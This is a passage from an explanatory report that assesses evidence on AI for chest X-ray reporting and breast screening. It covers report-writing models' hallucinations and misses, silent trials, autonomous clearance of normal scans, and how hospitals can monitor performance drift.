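Researchers call some of these errors *hallucinations*, but their definitions differ. Lim and colleagues count only information that a single frontal X-ray can't provide, such as a patient's history or a comparison with an earlier image. Under that definition, the nonexistent collapsed lung that MedVersa reported is an ordinary false positive, and a model with no hallucinations could still report disease that isn't there.

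Plausible hallucinations are probably more dangerous than absurd ones. Warren Gefter, a retired chest radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a chest X-ray report that mentions an artificial left hip. Any doctor who received that report would distrust it. But the word "unchanged" looks normal in a report, and a family doctor without the earlier X-ray can't tell that the model made it up.

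Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford who has evaluated more than ten report-writing models, told Palmer that they are generally poor at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

### Acceptable with or without corrections

A report contains many statements, so researchers often ask radiologists whether it is acceptable as a whole. The answer depends on whether a report that needs corrections can count as acceptable. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a 2025 study by Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues in Seoul. Seven chest radiologists judged reports from KARA-CXR 1.0.0.3, a model from the Korean company Soombit.ai.

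| | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable as written or with minor revision | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Acceptable as written | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity for abnormalities that warrant referral | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| Specificity | 81.0% | 93.6% |

Chance could explain the difference in the first row but not the others. The second row matters more for autonomous reporting, because nobody would make the minor revisions. Some of those revisions may have concerned only wording, so 66.8% isn't the share of reports that were safe. In a survey, most of the radiologists said the AI reports weren't yet reliable enough to replace their own.

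The choice of standard can make a model look more reliable. *CXR-LLaVA*, a test of another model, defines "successful autonomous reporting" as a report that needs no revision or only minor revision. By that definition, the model's success rate was 72.7%, compared with 84.0% for the original reports. Only 51.3% of the model's reports needed no revision, and the radiologists judged 22% unacceptable.

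KARA-CXR missed fewer abnormalities than the radiologists, but it missed 19% of the X-rays that warranted referral. ChestLink missed about 1% of abnormal X-rays in Denmark. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined abnormality differently, but ChestLink's operating point keeps misses rare by clearing few X-rays. A model that writes about every X-ray can't avoid the difficult ones this way.

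Models differ from one another far more than KARA-CXR differed from the radiologists. Hong compared four models: two "agent-based" models, which carry out a task in steps, one that specialises in radiology reports, and one general model. She presented the results at RSNA's 2025 meeting, and RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports them. Depending on the model, radiologists found 28% to 67% of the reports acceptable, and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations. RSNA doesn't name the models or give the number of X-rays.

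Seah's *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts* describes a 2026 study in which radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham compared four systems on 212 chest X-rays. The radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of the reports from Harrison.Rad 1 and 16% to 57% of those from the others. Seah is an executive of Harrison.ai, which makes Harrison.Rad 1. The study may also be a later version of Hong's comparison, so it may not be independent evidence.

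*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. The studies rarely counted omissions and invented findings consistently, and the review concluded that the evidence doesn't support claims that the software is ready for autonomous use.

### Five models in one emergency department

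Lim's team counted errors by type. They gave five models the chest X-rays of 478 patients who had come to a Seoul emergency department with fever or breathing problems and had a CT scan the same day. Three chest radiologists graded the AI reports and the original ones without knowing who or what had written them. The percentages below are shares of their gradings. The team used the CT scans to determine which patients had nodules or a collapsed lung.

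| | Serious, unacceptable miss | Acceptable as written | Hallucination | Clear language | Nodules or masses found, of 112 | Collapsed lungs found, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 78.1% | 23 | 7 |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 82.9% | 41 | 7 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 69.7% | 30 | 2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 78.4% | 8 | 5 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% | 4 | 4 |
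| Lingshu | 43.0% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 88.0% | 1 | 0 |

AIRead did better than the radiologists on most measures, but the study team included a member of Soombit.ai, the company that makes it. The radiologists were also working under unusual pressure, because a national strike by junior doctors fell within the study period. AIRead found more nodules than the radiologists, but it also reported a nodule or mass in 46 patients who had none on CT, compared with 11 for the radiologists. Nobody could have found all 112 nodules from the X-rays, because CT shows many that are invisible on an X-ray.

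Lingshu's reports were among the clearest, and they missed the most, so a doctor can't judge a report's accuracy by how well it reads.

MedGemma's reports had a median length of 275 words, compared with five for the radiologists' reports, and often listed possibilities. For the 26-year-old man, it mentioned the collapsed lung but described the squashed tissue beside it as a possible tumour, infection or fluid. A report that lists many possibilities rarely misses anything, but it doesn't help a doctor decide what to do. The wording of the request may be partly responsible. Lim and colleagues report in their supplement that they told MedGemma only to "Describe this X-ray", but asked Lingshu for findings and an impression.

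### The same model at different hospitals

The mix of normal and abnormal scans affects these models even more than it affects classifiers. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models on 10,000 examinations from 67 American sites, and scored their reports automatically against the originals. MAIRA-2's reports were free of significant errors for 92% of normal examinations but only 42% of abnormal ones. Under a stricter standard, 11% of its reports on abnormal examinations had no "actionable" error.

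If MAIRA-2 kept its rates of 92% on normal X-rays and 42% on abnormal ones everywhere, 82% of its reports would be free of significant errors at a clinic where 80% of X-rays are normal, and 57% at an emergency department where 30% are normal. A program that gave every X-ray the same normal report would be right about 80% of the time at the clinic, so an average of 82% there is much less impressive than it looks.

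The models' ranking also changed from site to site. MedVersa came first at several of the 30 largest sites but 17th, 19th and 20th at three others. Ranks exaggerate small differences, and the first ten models were within 4% of one another on the score that determined the overall ranking. Zhang and colleagues add that some of the variation may reflect how radiologists at each site write and not how well the models detect disease. Even so, a hospital can't assume that the model with the best national average will be best for its own patients.

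### General-purpose models and tests without the image

OpenAI's general chatbots, which some hospitals might consider using, did poorly in three evaluations. GPT-4V came 22nd of 24 in Zhang's comparison, and EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs* describes an earlier study by Hong in which radiologists most often ranked GPT-4V's reports last. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models. Seah reports a newer test, a mock British radiology examination with a pass mark of 73.2, in which GPT-5.4 scored 44 and Harrison.ai's Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored 86.5. Harrison.ai wrote the examination and hasn't released it, so outsiders can't check the result, and GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

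A good score can also come from the text that accompanies an image. Testers can check for this by replacing the image with a blank one or another patient's, and leaving the text unchanged. If the model still reports an enlarged heart from a blank image, that finding came from the text or from phrasing it learned in training. However, a blank image is unlike anything in the training data, as were the X-rays with the lungs blacked out that Sourget's team used. Another patient's X-ray avoids this problem because it is realistic, and the findings in the report should change with it.

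In Lim's study, the researchers withheld earlier scans and clinical details from all five models. Four of them still referred to such information, or to other things they had no access to, in 5% to 17% of gradings.

### The debate at the RSNA

In a debate at the RSNA's 2025 meeting, Saurabh Jha, also of the University of Pennsylvania, argued that AI should interpret chest X-rays autonomously. Klenske reported in the meeting's daily bulletin that Jha thinks doctors order chest X-rays so often that the images no longer serve for diagnosis and mostly confirm that a procedure worked, such as the placement of a feeding tube. He compared the X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine reports without a pathologist confirming the number. He asked why anyone would use AI if a radiologist has to check every X-ray, when radiologists could spend the time on harder cases.

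Jha didn't want the software to write long reports. According to Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Jha would want it to answer three questions about X-rays from mobile machines: where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs contain more or less air than before, and whether there is a collapsed lung.

Gefter replied that current models aren't accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. Autonomous use would also require continuous monitoring for changes in performance, which he said doesn't exist yet. He accepted autonomy for narrow tasks, such as identifying normal X-rays or screening for tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce. For everything else, he preferred that AI handle the findings it can identify with certainty and pass the rest to a radiologist.

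Hong, whom the organisers asked to judge, thought both had a point. She set three conditions for autonomy: no hallucinations, consistent performance across all findings, and a clear legal and regulatory framework. She expects developers to solve the hallucination problem soon. In an informal poll by the RSNA's bulletin, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter.

Jha's argument is strongest for patients in intensive care who have daily X-rays and a known diagnosis. It doesn't fit the man with the cough, whose doctor ordered the X-ray to find out what was wrong. The evidence for intensive care is also thin. In Hwang's study, the direct comparison with radiologists covered only the other settings, according to ReachMD. At Northwestern, a system that used the model's reports to look for unexpected collapsed lungs found 24 of the 33 that warranted a call to the patient's doctors. Radiologists had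 described eight of the nine it missed as small, suspected or uncertain.

Korean chest radiologists took nearly the opposite view from Jha's about where to start. For their society's position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, 20 of them tried drafting software on 60 X-rays. They endorsed the software only for health screening, and only if a radiologist validates each report, according to a blog post by jryoungw in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*.

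Nobody can verify Hong's first condition exactly, because a model that wrote 3,000 reports without a hallucination could still have a true hallucination rate as high as one in 1,000. A simple program could easily block some hallucinations, such as comparisons with an earlier scan that doesn't exist, by checking the archive. An invented nodule is much harder to catch because someone or something has to read the image again.

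### Why one threshold can't control these errors

A hospital can trade misses for false alarms by moving a classifier's threshold, but a report-writing model has no such control. It mentions a nodule when the words for one are more probable than the alternatives, which depends on the image, the prompt, the preceding words and the habits of the radiologists whose reports it learned from. In effect, each finding has its own hidden threshold. In Lim's study, AIRead detected 87% of enlarged hearts, with a specificity of 78%, but 37% of nodules and masses, with a specificity of 87%. Changing the prompt might make it miss fewer nodules, but it could also change every other sentence in the report.

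Developers can restore some control by adding a classifier, which KARA-CXR already combines with its text generator. They could then set thresholds for which findings the report mentions, but this wouldn't prevent a wrong side, a wrong severity or an invented comparison. Jha's three questions would also help, because the answer to "Is there a collapsed lung?" can have its own threshold. Gefter's proposal puts a threshold on the model's certainty, which works only if statements the model is more certain of are also more likely to be correct at the hospital using it.

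Differences between sites are harder to detect and repair in report-writing models than in classifiers. If a new scanner lowers all of a classifier's scores by the same amount, a hospital can compensate by lowering the threshold. The same scanner might make a report-writing model leave out faint nodules, describe fluid as accurately as before and report more hearts as enlarged. The reports' average acceptability could stay the same, so a hospital has to count each kind of error separately.

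Errors on rare findings are hard to measure because few patients have them. Only 9 of Lim's 478 patients had a collapsed lung, so collecting 100 such cases would take about 5,300 similar patients. Draft reports can contain thousands of different findings, and Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of Cognita, told Palmer that testing every one would be infeasible. A hospital would have to test for the errors that could harm patients most. It would also need experts to judge the reports against the images, because comparing them with its own old reports would count differences in style as errors.

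## Silent trials and prospective use

Most of the studies described so far ran software on old scans. A hospital may have bought new machines or begun to see different patients since those scans were taken, and researchers often leave out scans that are incomplete or hard to process. In a silent trial, researchers run the software on each new examination from the machines in use that day, but doctors don't see its reports. This lets researchers discover that a threshold no longer fits without putting any patient at risk, though they can't learn how doctors would respond to the reports.

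### A year of chest X-rays at five NHS hospitals

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month silent trial of Annalise CXR Enterprise at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites in Britain. Annalise sells the product to assist radiologists or to sort their queue. The researchers had a modest use in mind, with radiologists reading other X-rays before those the software classifies as normal.

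A hospital's choices can affect which X-rays this kind of software classifies as normal. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a study of an earlier version, explains that the software can detect up to 124 findings and that each hospital must decide in advance which of them make an X-ray a priority. Two hospitals with the same software could therefore get different results if only one of them put healed fractures on its list.

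In the silent trial, the software classified 12,422 of 63,083 adult X-rays (20%) as normal. Its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 35%, measured against radiologists' reports that a language-processing program had sorted into normal and abnormal. Of the X-rays the software classified as normal, about 11,670 had reports sorted as normal and about 750 had reports sorted as abnormal. Experts reviewed the disagreements, removed 412 in which the program had misclassified the report, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

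| The 31 misses divided by | Rate |
|---|---|
| all 63,083 X-rays | 0.05% |
| the roughly 29,600 X-rays with abnormal reports | 0.10% |
| the 12,422 X-rays that the software called normal | 0.25% |

Storey and colleagues report the first rate. The third, about one in 400, is the risk that a patient's normal report would have been seriously wrong if the software had issued final reports. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be between one in 280 and one in 590. ChestLink had 15 significant misses in Birmingham, or one in 650 of its clearances, and chance could explain the difference between the two products.

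The 412 labelling errors show how unreliable the uncorrected figures are. If they all concerned X-rays that the software had called normal, more than half of the software's apparent misses were the language program's mistakes, and the software's sensitivity was nearly 99%. But the language program presumably also classed some abnormal reports as normal. If the software called those X-rays normal too, no expert looked at them, because experts reviewed only the cases where the two disagreed. Even the corrected count therefore leaves out any real misses of this kind.

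The abstract combines the results from the five sites, so it doesn't show whether the miss rate varied between them. Even separate results might not show this reliably, because there were only 31 misses. If the sites were equally large and one had twice the miss rate of each of the others, it would account for about 10 of the misses. But if every site had the same miss rate, at least one would still have 10 or more misses by chance in about a third of such trials.

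Most of the missed lesions were subtle or "overlapping" (presumably in front of or behind a rib, the heart or another structure). Radiologists also find such lesions difficult, so they probably missed some of the same ones.

### Errors that the software and the radiologist share

*Partial verification* means that researchers establish the true state of only some scans, chosen partly by the software's own result. In the silent trial, nobody re-read the roughly 11,670 X-rays that were normal according to both the software and the report. An X-ray in this group counted as a correct clearance even if a tumour was visible on it.

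Let M be the true number of significant misses among the cleared scans, and r the share of those that the radiologist missed as well. A review of disagreements can find only the rest:

misses found = M (1 − r), so M = misses found / (1 − r)

The trial provides no estimate of r. *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* cites an estimate that radiologists miss 19% of early lung cancers that appear as nodules on chest X-rays. If r were 19%, the 31 misses would become 38. This assumes that the lesions the software missed were no harder than average for the radiologist to detect, which is unlikely because most of them were subtle. If r were 50%, there would be 62 misses, or one in 200 automatic reports, and if it were 80%, there would be 155.

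Breast screening does provide one, because many of the cancers that everybody missed are found later. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used Norwegian mammograms from 2004 to 2021, each read by two radiologists. The researchers counted the cancers in the 70% of examinations (about 712,000) that the AI scored lowest.

| | All cancers | Cancers in the lowest-scoring 70% |
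|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 5,977 | 107 (1.8%) |
| Found between screenings | 1,812 | 625 (34.5%) |

About one in 6,700 cleared mammograms would have belonged to a woman with cancer, counting only the cancers that radiologists found. Including interval cancers raises this to about one in 970. The radiologists' findings therefore include only one in seven of the cancers among the cleared mammograms.

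The larger count overstates the software's failures, however, because some interval cancers weren't visible on the screening mammogram. Random scoring would have put 70% of the interval cancers in the lowest-scoring group. The software put 34.5% there, which suggests that it picked up signs of many cancers that the radiologists had let pass. The smaller count includes some cancers that weren't borderline, since both radiologists had given 12 of the 107 a suspicion score above 2 out of 5.

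A hospital can ignore shared errors if it wants to know how much worse off patients would be without the radiologist, because the affected patients would have received a normal report either way. Reviewing the disagreements is then the right method, provided the reviewers judge them fairly. Shared errors matter if the hospital wants to tell patients how often an automatic normal report is wrong. They also matter if it wants to compare two products tested at hospitals with better and worse radiologists, because software can appear safer where radiologists miss more.

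Experts can estimate the shared errors by re-reading a random sample of the agreed normal scans. If they re-read 1,000 of the 11,670 X-rays and found two significant misses, they could expect about 23 in the full set, though the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 84.

### Google's mammography system in London

Google intends its mammography system to serve as an independent second reader, not to report autonomously. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Christopher Kelly and colleagues, many of them at Google, tested the system first on old mammograms and then silently on new ones.

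The old mammograms came from 115,973 women aged 50 to 70 at five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Within 39 months, 2,001 of the women had a cancer diagnosis: 876 at that screening, 336 before the next screening and 789 at it. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first radiologist to read the mammograms. When the researchers counted only the cancers found at the first screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. They also simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. The combination found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had found.

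For the silent trial, the researchers connected the system to two services with 12 screening sites across London between November 2023 and February 2024. The analysis covered 9,266 of 10,878 examinations. Reasons for exclusion included breast implants and missing or extra images. An autonomous service with similar rules would have to send about 15% of its mammograms straight to radiologists.

The researchers had set a separate threshold for each service using data from around 2016. After about two weeks they checked the *recall rate*, the share of women whom a reader would call back for more tests, and raised both thresholds.

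| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI's recall rate, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader's recall rate, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was an AI recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. The first service just met it, but the second was still 5.3 points above the first reader's rate. Two weeks of current data were a better guide than the old data, but still unreliable.

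The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so the system still ranked cancers above healthy breasts, and the problem was the threshold. For this comparison, the researchers followed all the women for only three months, so the AUC mainly covers cancers that radiologists found and is weak evidence about cancers that both they and the AI missed. Other programmes can't count on such a high AUC. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, gives an average of about 0.89 and a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting.

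In the old mammograms, the AI's recall rate was 6.3% on 77,840 examinations from an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% on 4,692 from its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. This difference was not visible in the combined Hologic results because the Lorad Selenia supplied most of the images. By 2023 the Selenia Dimensions was in wider use, and the recall rates in London were close to 10.9%. Kelly and colleagues think other changes also contributed, including stricter human readers, especially at the second service, and a different mix of patients.

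Both the AI's and the radiologists' results also varied widely from week to week. The trial averaged roughly 500 examinations per service per week. If the true recall rate were 10%, chance alone would produce weekly rates between about 7% and 13%. The whole trial included only 73 cancers, or about four per service per week, so a sudden fall in sensitivity could go unnoticed for months.

On the old mammograms, the AI's performance relative to the first reader did not differ notably by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. In two small groups, however, a sensitivity more than 5 points below the reader's remained possible. Among women from the most deprived tenth of areas, the AI's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but the plausible range ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. Among women of mixed ethnicity, who had only 21 cancers, it was about 5 points lower,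 with a range from 16 points lower to no difference. The AI also tended to overestimate risk for Asian women and for women in their fifties, more so outside the range of thresholds used.

The researchers estimate that a firm answer would take 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, which they say means 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the detection rate in their own data, finding that many cancers would take about 20,000 to 26,000 examinations. They also excluded women under 68 who never came back for another screening, who may include some of those with the poorest access to care.

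A silent trial can test how images reach the software, but not how results get back to the patient's record. In the London trial, the AI typically finished within 18 minutes of the examination, while the first radiologist took two days. The national screening software had no function for accepting the AI's results, and eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed still relied on paper forms to track each reading. Staff regarded the paper as a safeguard against sending a woman the wrong result. The trial therefore could not have detected a normal result being filed under the wrong name.

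### Automatic normal reports for family doctors

Two NHS hospital groups have gone further than a silent trial. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of red dot, software from Behold.ai, on chest X-rays requested by family doctors. Somerset introduced it in December 2022, and Calderdale and Huddersfield in March 2023. The software produced a result in about seven seconds and generated reports classing the lowest-scoring X-rays as normal.

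Although the paper calls this autonomous reporting, a radiologist then checked every cleared X-ray, on average within four hours and nearly always within a day. A wrong report could have misled a family doctor, but only until that check. All five authors work for Behold.ai, hold its stock or options, or both.

Over six weeks in April and May 2023, the software processed 4,654 X-rays and, by the study's count, cleared 930 (20%). The auditing radiologists considered 36 of the cleared X-rays abnormal. That is 0.77% of all the X-rays, the rate given in the abstract, but 3.9% of the cleared ones. The auditors judged none of the 36 clinically significant.

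The auditors looked at every cleared X-ray, so they could count abnormalities that no earlier report had mentioned. This avoids the main problem of the Annalise trial. But one radiologist did 84% of the audits alone, presumably knowing that the software had found each X-ray normal. Nobody audited the flagged X-rays, so the software's sensitivity is unknown.

Finding no significant misses in 930 clearances is also compatible with a true rate as high as one in 310, which is worse than the one in 400 measured for Annalise. The paper defined "significant" narrowly. Its published list has seven entries, including nodules, fluid around the lung and a collapsed lung, but not pneumonia. The only miss the paper illustrates is atelectasis, an area of lung that has lost its air, which isn't on the list either.

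Ten of the 36 errors involved long-standing bone abnormalities, such as old rib fractures. Nine came from poor images: four cut off the bottom corners of the lungs, three cut off the tops, and two showed a rotated patient. These input failures are predictable from a risk analysis, and an automatic check of the framing should have stopped most of them. Under a looser definition of normal, closer to what the hospitals' own doctors would report, the number of errors falls from 36 to 22.

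Smith and colleagues conclude that the software is robust because its results were so similar at the two sites. The auditors found 16 errors among 403 clearances in Somerset (4.0%) and 20 among 527 in Calderdale and Huddersfield (3.8%). That conclusion is too strong, for several reasons:

- The numbers are small. The true rates could differ by about 2.5 percentage points.
- In live use, the two sites cleared different shares of their X-rays. The researchers moved both thresholds afterwards so that each site cleared exactly 20%. Since the auditors had seen only X-rays that the software cleared live, the live rates were presumably at least 20%, and the study leaves out the highest-scoring clearances, where errors are most likely.
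- Some of the software's training images came from the hospitals in the study, so neither site shows how it would do at an unfamiliar one.
- The errors were of different kinds. Poor pictures made up 7 of the 16 in Somerset but 2 of the 20 at the other site. This may be chance, but it shows how two sites can have the same error rate and need different remedies.

The original thresholds came from about 1,000 older X-rays at each site. Somerset's dated from the summer of 2021, well over a year before the software went live. The same practice caused trouble in London, where the delay was much longer.

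A clinic in Singapore has tried a more cautious arrangement with Lunit's assistive software. According to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, family doctors there can review an X-ray the software marks as normal and act on it immediately. A radiologist then reports it by the next day. The radiologist can still correct a missed finding, but the patient may already have gone home.

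### Mammograms that the software clears

In breast screening, the AITIC trial in Córdoba comes close to testing autonomous reporting. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes its design. Between March 2022 and January 2024, Esperanza Elías-Cabot's team applied two strategies to the examinations of 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI strategy, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and classed those scoring 7 or lower as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

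Transpara cleared 19,917 examinations (63.6%). No radiologist read these under the AI strategy, but radiologists read all of them twice under the standard strategy. A cancer the software missed could therefore still be found, so the trial doesn't show what happens when no radiologist reads a mammogram. ScreenPoint Medical sells Transpara as a reading aid, and its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) states that Transpara's current European certificate doesn't cover autonomous use.

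| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found more cancers overall, but this doesn't show that clearing examinations is harmless. The 54 extra cancers came from examinations that radiologists read with the software's help, since clearing an examination can't detect a cancer. Of the 24 cancers that only the standard strategy found, Transpara had cleared 11, and the radiologists in the AI strategy had missed the other 13. A programme that let the software clear examinations but gave radiologists no help with the rest would have lost those 11 and gained none, finding 5.6% fewer cancers.

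ScreenPoint compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without it. The AI strategy as a whole missed 24, so the fair comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy. The company also reports that 91% of the cancers missed by the AI strategy had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers, which suggests that they were hard to see.

Nine of the 11 cancers that the software wrongly cleared were in examinations by *tomosynthesis*, which takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast in thin slices. Only about 45% of the women had tomosynthesis, and the others had ordinary mammograms. The software wrongly cleared a cancer in about one in 1,000 tomosynthesis clearances, compared with one in 5,400 for ordinary mammograms. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, although 11 cancers are too few to measure the gap well. The same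 cut-off score of 7 may be less safe for tomosynthesis than for ordinary mammograms.

Results from Norway suggest that the loss also depends on the product or the programme. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a retrospective study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations there. Using AI to choose which examinations radiologists read could have cut their reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In the million Norwegian mammograms, clearing 70% of examinations would have missed 1.8%. Transpara cleared a smaller share of examinations in Córdoba and missed a larger share of cancers.

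Córdoba's figures don't include interval cancers. If these were as common among the cleared women there as among the lowest-scoring 70% in Norway, there would be about 17 of them, in addition to the 11 cancers that radiologists caught. The standard readers would also have missed those 17.

Press reports disagree about whether the AI strategy's recall rate was statistically noninferior, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin. Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it was, while OncoDaily writes that it was not. OncoDaily must be right, because the margin was a relative increase of 5% and the recall rate rose by 14.8%.

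MASAI, a large Swedish trial, also used Transpara but kept a radiologist on every case. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read examinations with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 89 and 73.8% for standard double reading.

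This is good evidence for replacing one of two readers, but not for replacing both, because the remaining radiologist could catch a cancer that the software had given a low score. The trial's researchers also say, in a statement quoted by AJMC (2026), that their results don't support replacing health professionals with AI. To judge autonomous reporting, we need to know how many cancers the single radiologist found among the low-scoring mammograms, since autonomous software would have cleared those.

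Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, was even further from autonomous use. Two radiologists read every examination and the AI served as a third reader, so it could add a suspicion but couldn't clear anyone.

A British trial called EDITH may show more about differences between machines. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reported in November that it was enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites. The trial compares ordinary double reading with two uses of AI, as the second reader and as triage. In the triage group, a single expert reads the mammograms that the software rates as unlikely to show cancer. In its *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), the University of Warwick promises women that a human expert will look at every image. The investigators also plan to compare accuracy by AI vendor, mammography machine and group of women, according to the ISRCTN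 trial registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. About 5,000 of the women should have a cancer found at screening, so that comparison could measure differences that were only suggested by the Swiss study, which had 35 cancers on its Philips machines.

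## Monitoring and incident reports from routine use

A trial lasts months or, at most, a few years. Routine use of the same system may span several scanner upgrades, a winter epidemic and a new software version, any of which could change its miss rate. To find problems, hospitals and manufacturers monitor numbers that the system produces every day, and they investigate individual errors and report them to a regulator. Neither method is good at finding missed disease in autonomous reporting, because nobody looks at the scans the system has cleared.

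### What a hospital can measure, and when

Guan and colleagues divide model monitoring by whether the true diagnoses are known. If they are, a hospital can calculate sensitivity every month and raise an alarm when it falls too far below the value from validation. If they aren't, the hospital can only compare the model's scores this month with earlier ones and raise an alarm if they differ too much. An autonomous service falls between these two cases because radiologists read the scans it flags but not the ones it clears.

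| What the hospital monitors | When it is available | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner model and software version in each image file | Same day | A new machine or an upgrade |
| Share of images that the software rejects | Same day | Badly framed pictures, or examinations of the wrong kind |
| Scores and clearance rate | Same day | A scanner or a mix of patients that moves many scores |
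| Recall rate and cancers found among flagged scans | Days to weeks | More false alarms, or a large loss of sensitivity |
| A second reading of some cleared scans | Days to weeks | Misses that a radiologist can see |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | One to three years | Misses, including those that radiologists would have shared |

Large, sudden changes are easy to see in the same-day numbers. The imaginary scanner that lowered every score by 0.5 raised the clearance rate from 63% to 77%. At the 63% rate, a hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would usually see the number cleared vary by chance between about 53 and 72, so the new scanner's effect would probably be noticeable on the first day.

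Interval cancers are much better evidence of misses, but they are few and slow to appear. At the rate in the million Norwegian mammograms, a programme that clears 20,000 mammograms a year would later find about 18 interval cancers among them. The count could vary by chance from about 10 to 26. If women come for screening every two years, the programme will have cleared another 40,000 mammograms before the count is complete. Chest X-rays have no fixed screening round, so a hospital would have to search its records for later CT scans and diagnoses to find misses.

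The AI can also change while everything else stays the same. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 answered questions from a radiology training examination and, several months later, answered 25.5% of them differently. A hospital can check for this by resubmitting the same stored images and comparing the results.

### Changed images and changed accuracy

Images can change without changing the error rate. A scanner upgrade might alter the lettering in the corner of each X-ray, which any comparison of images would detect, but the software may ignore the lettering. If a hospital starts to X-ray fewer women, its images will look different on average, but the miss rate will stay the same if the software works equally well for men and women with the same diseases. An alarm therefore shows only that the images have changed, and somebody still has to find out whether the change does any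 harm.

The reverse problem, a rise in the miss rate that barely changes the clearance rate, is more serious. Suppose the imaginary hospital keeps its old scanner, but its patients' disease becomes subtler, so that only the abnormal scans score 0.5 lower. The miss rate rises from 6.7% to 15.9%, as it did with the new scanner. But because only one scan in ten is abnormal, the clearance rate rises only from 62.9% to 63.8%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rise from ordinary variation, the hospital would need about 22,000 X-rays, which would take about seven months to collect at 100 a day.

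In breast screening, where about six women in 1,000 have cancer, the same loss of sensitivity would raise the clearance rate by less than 0.06 percentage points. Detecting that increase would take more than 5 million mammograms. When disease is rare, the clearance rate depends almost entirely on healthy patients, so it can stay steady while the software misses more than twice as many cancers.

The number of clinically significant misses can rise even when the images don't change. If new guidelines recommend follow-up for smaller nodules, some X-rays that the software was previously right to clear now count as significant misses. Guan and colleagues give updated guidelines as an example of concept shift.

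### Identifying the kind of shift automatically

An alarm is more useful if it indicates the cause, since a scanner problem and a rise in prevalence need different remedies. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method in 2024 that tries to identify the cause without diagnoses for the new scans. It needs a reference set similar to the sample on which the hospital or manufacturer validated the software.

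1. Compare the scores. A *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* finds the largest gap between the two sets of scores, measured as the share that fall below any given value.
2. Compare the images. A separate network, trained without disease labels, turns each image into an embedding. The method then calculates a distance between the two sets, the *maximum mean discrepancy*. Squared, it equals (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets). To see how large a distance chance would produce, a program shuffles the images between the sets many times.
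3. Raise an alarm if either comparison shows a significant difference, after a correction for having run several tests.
4. Estimate the new prevalence from the scores.
5. Resample the reference set so that it has the same prevalence.
6. Compare the images again. If the difference has disappeared, the method attributes the alarm to prevalence alone.
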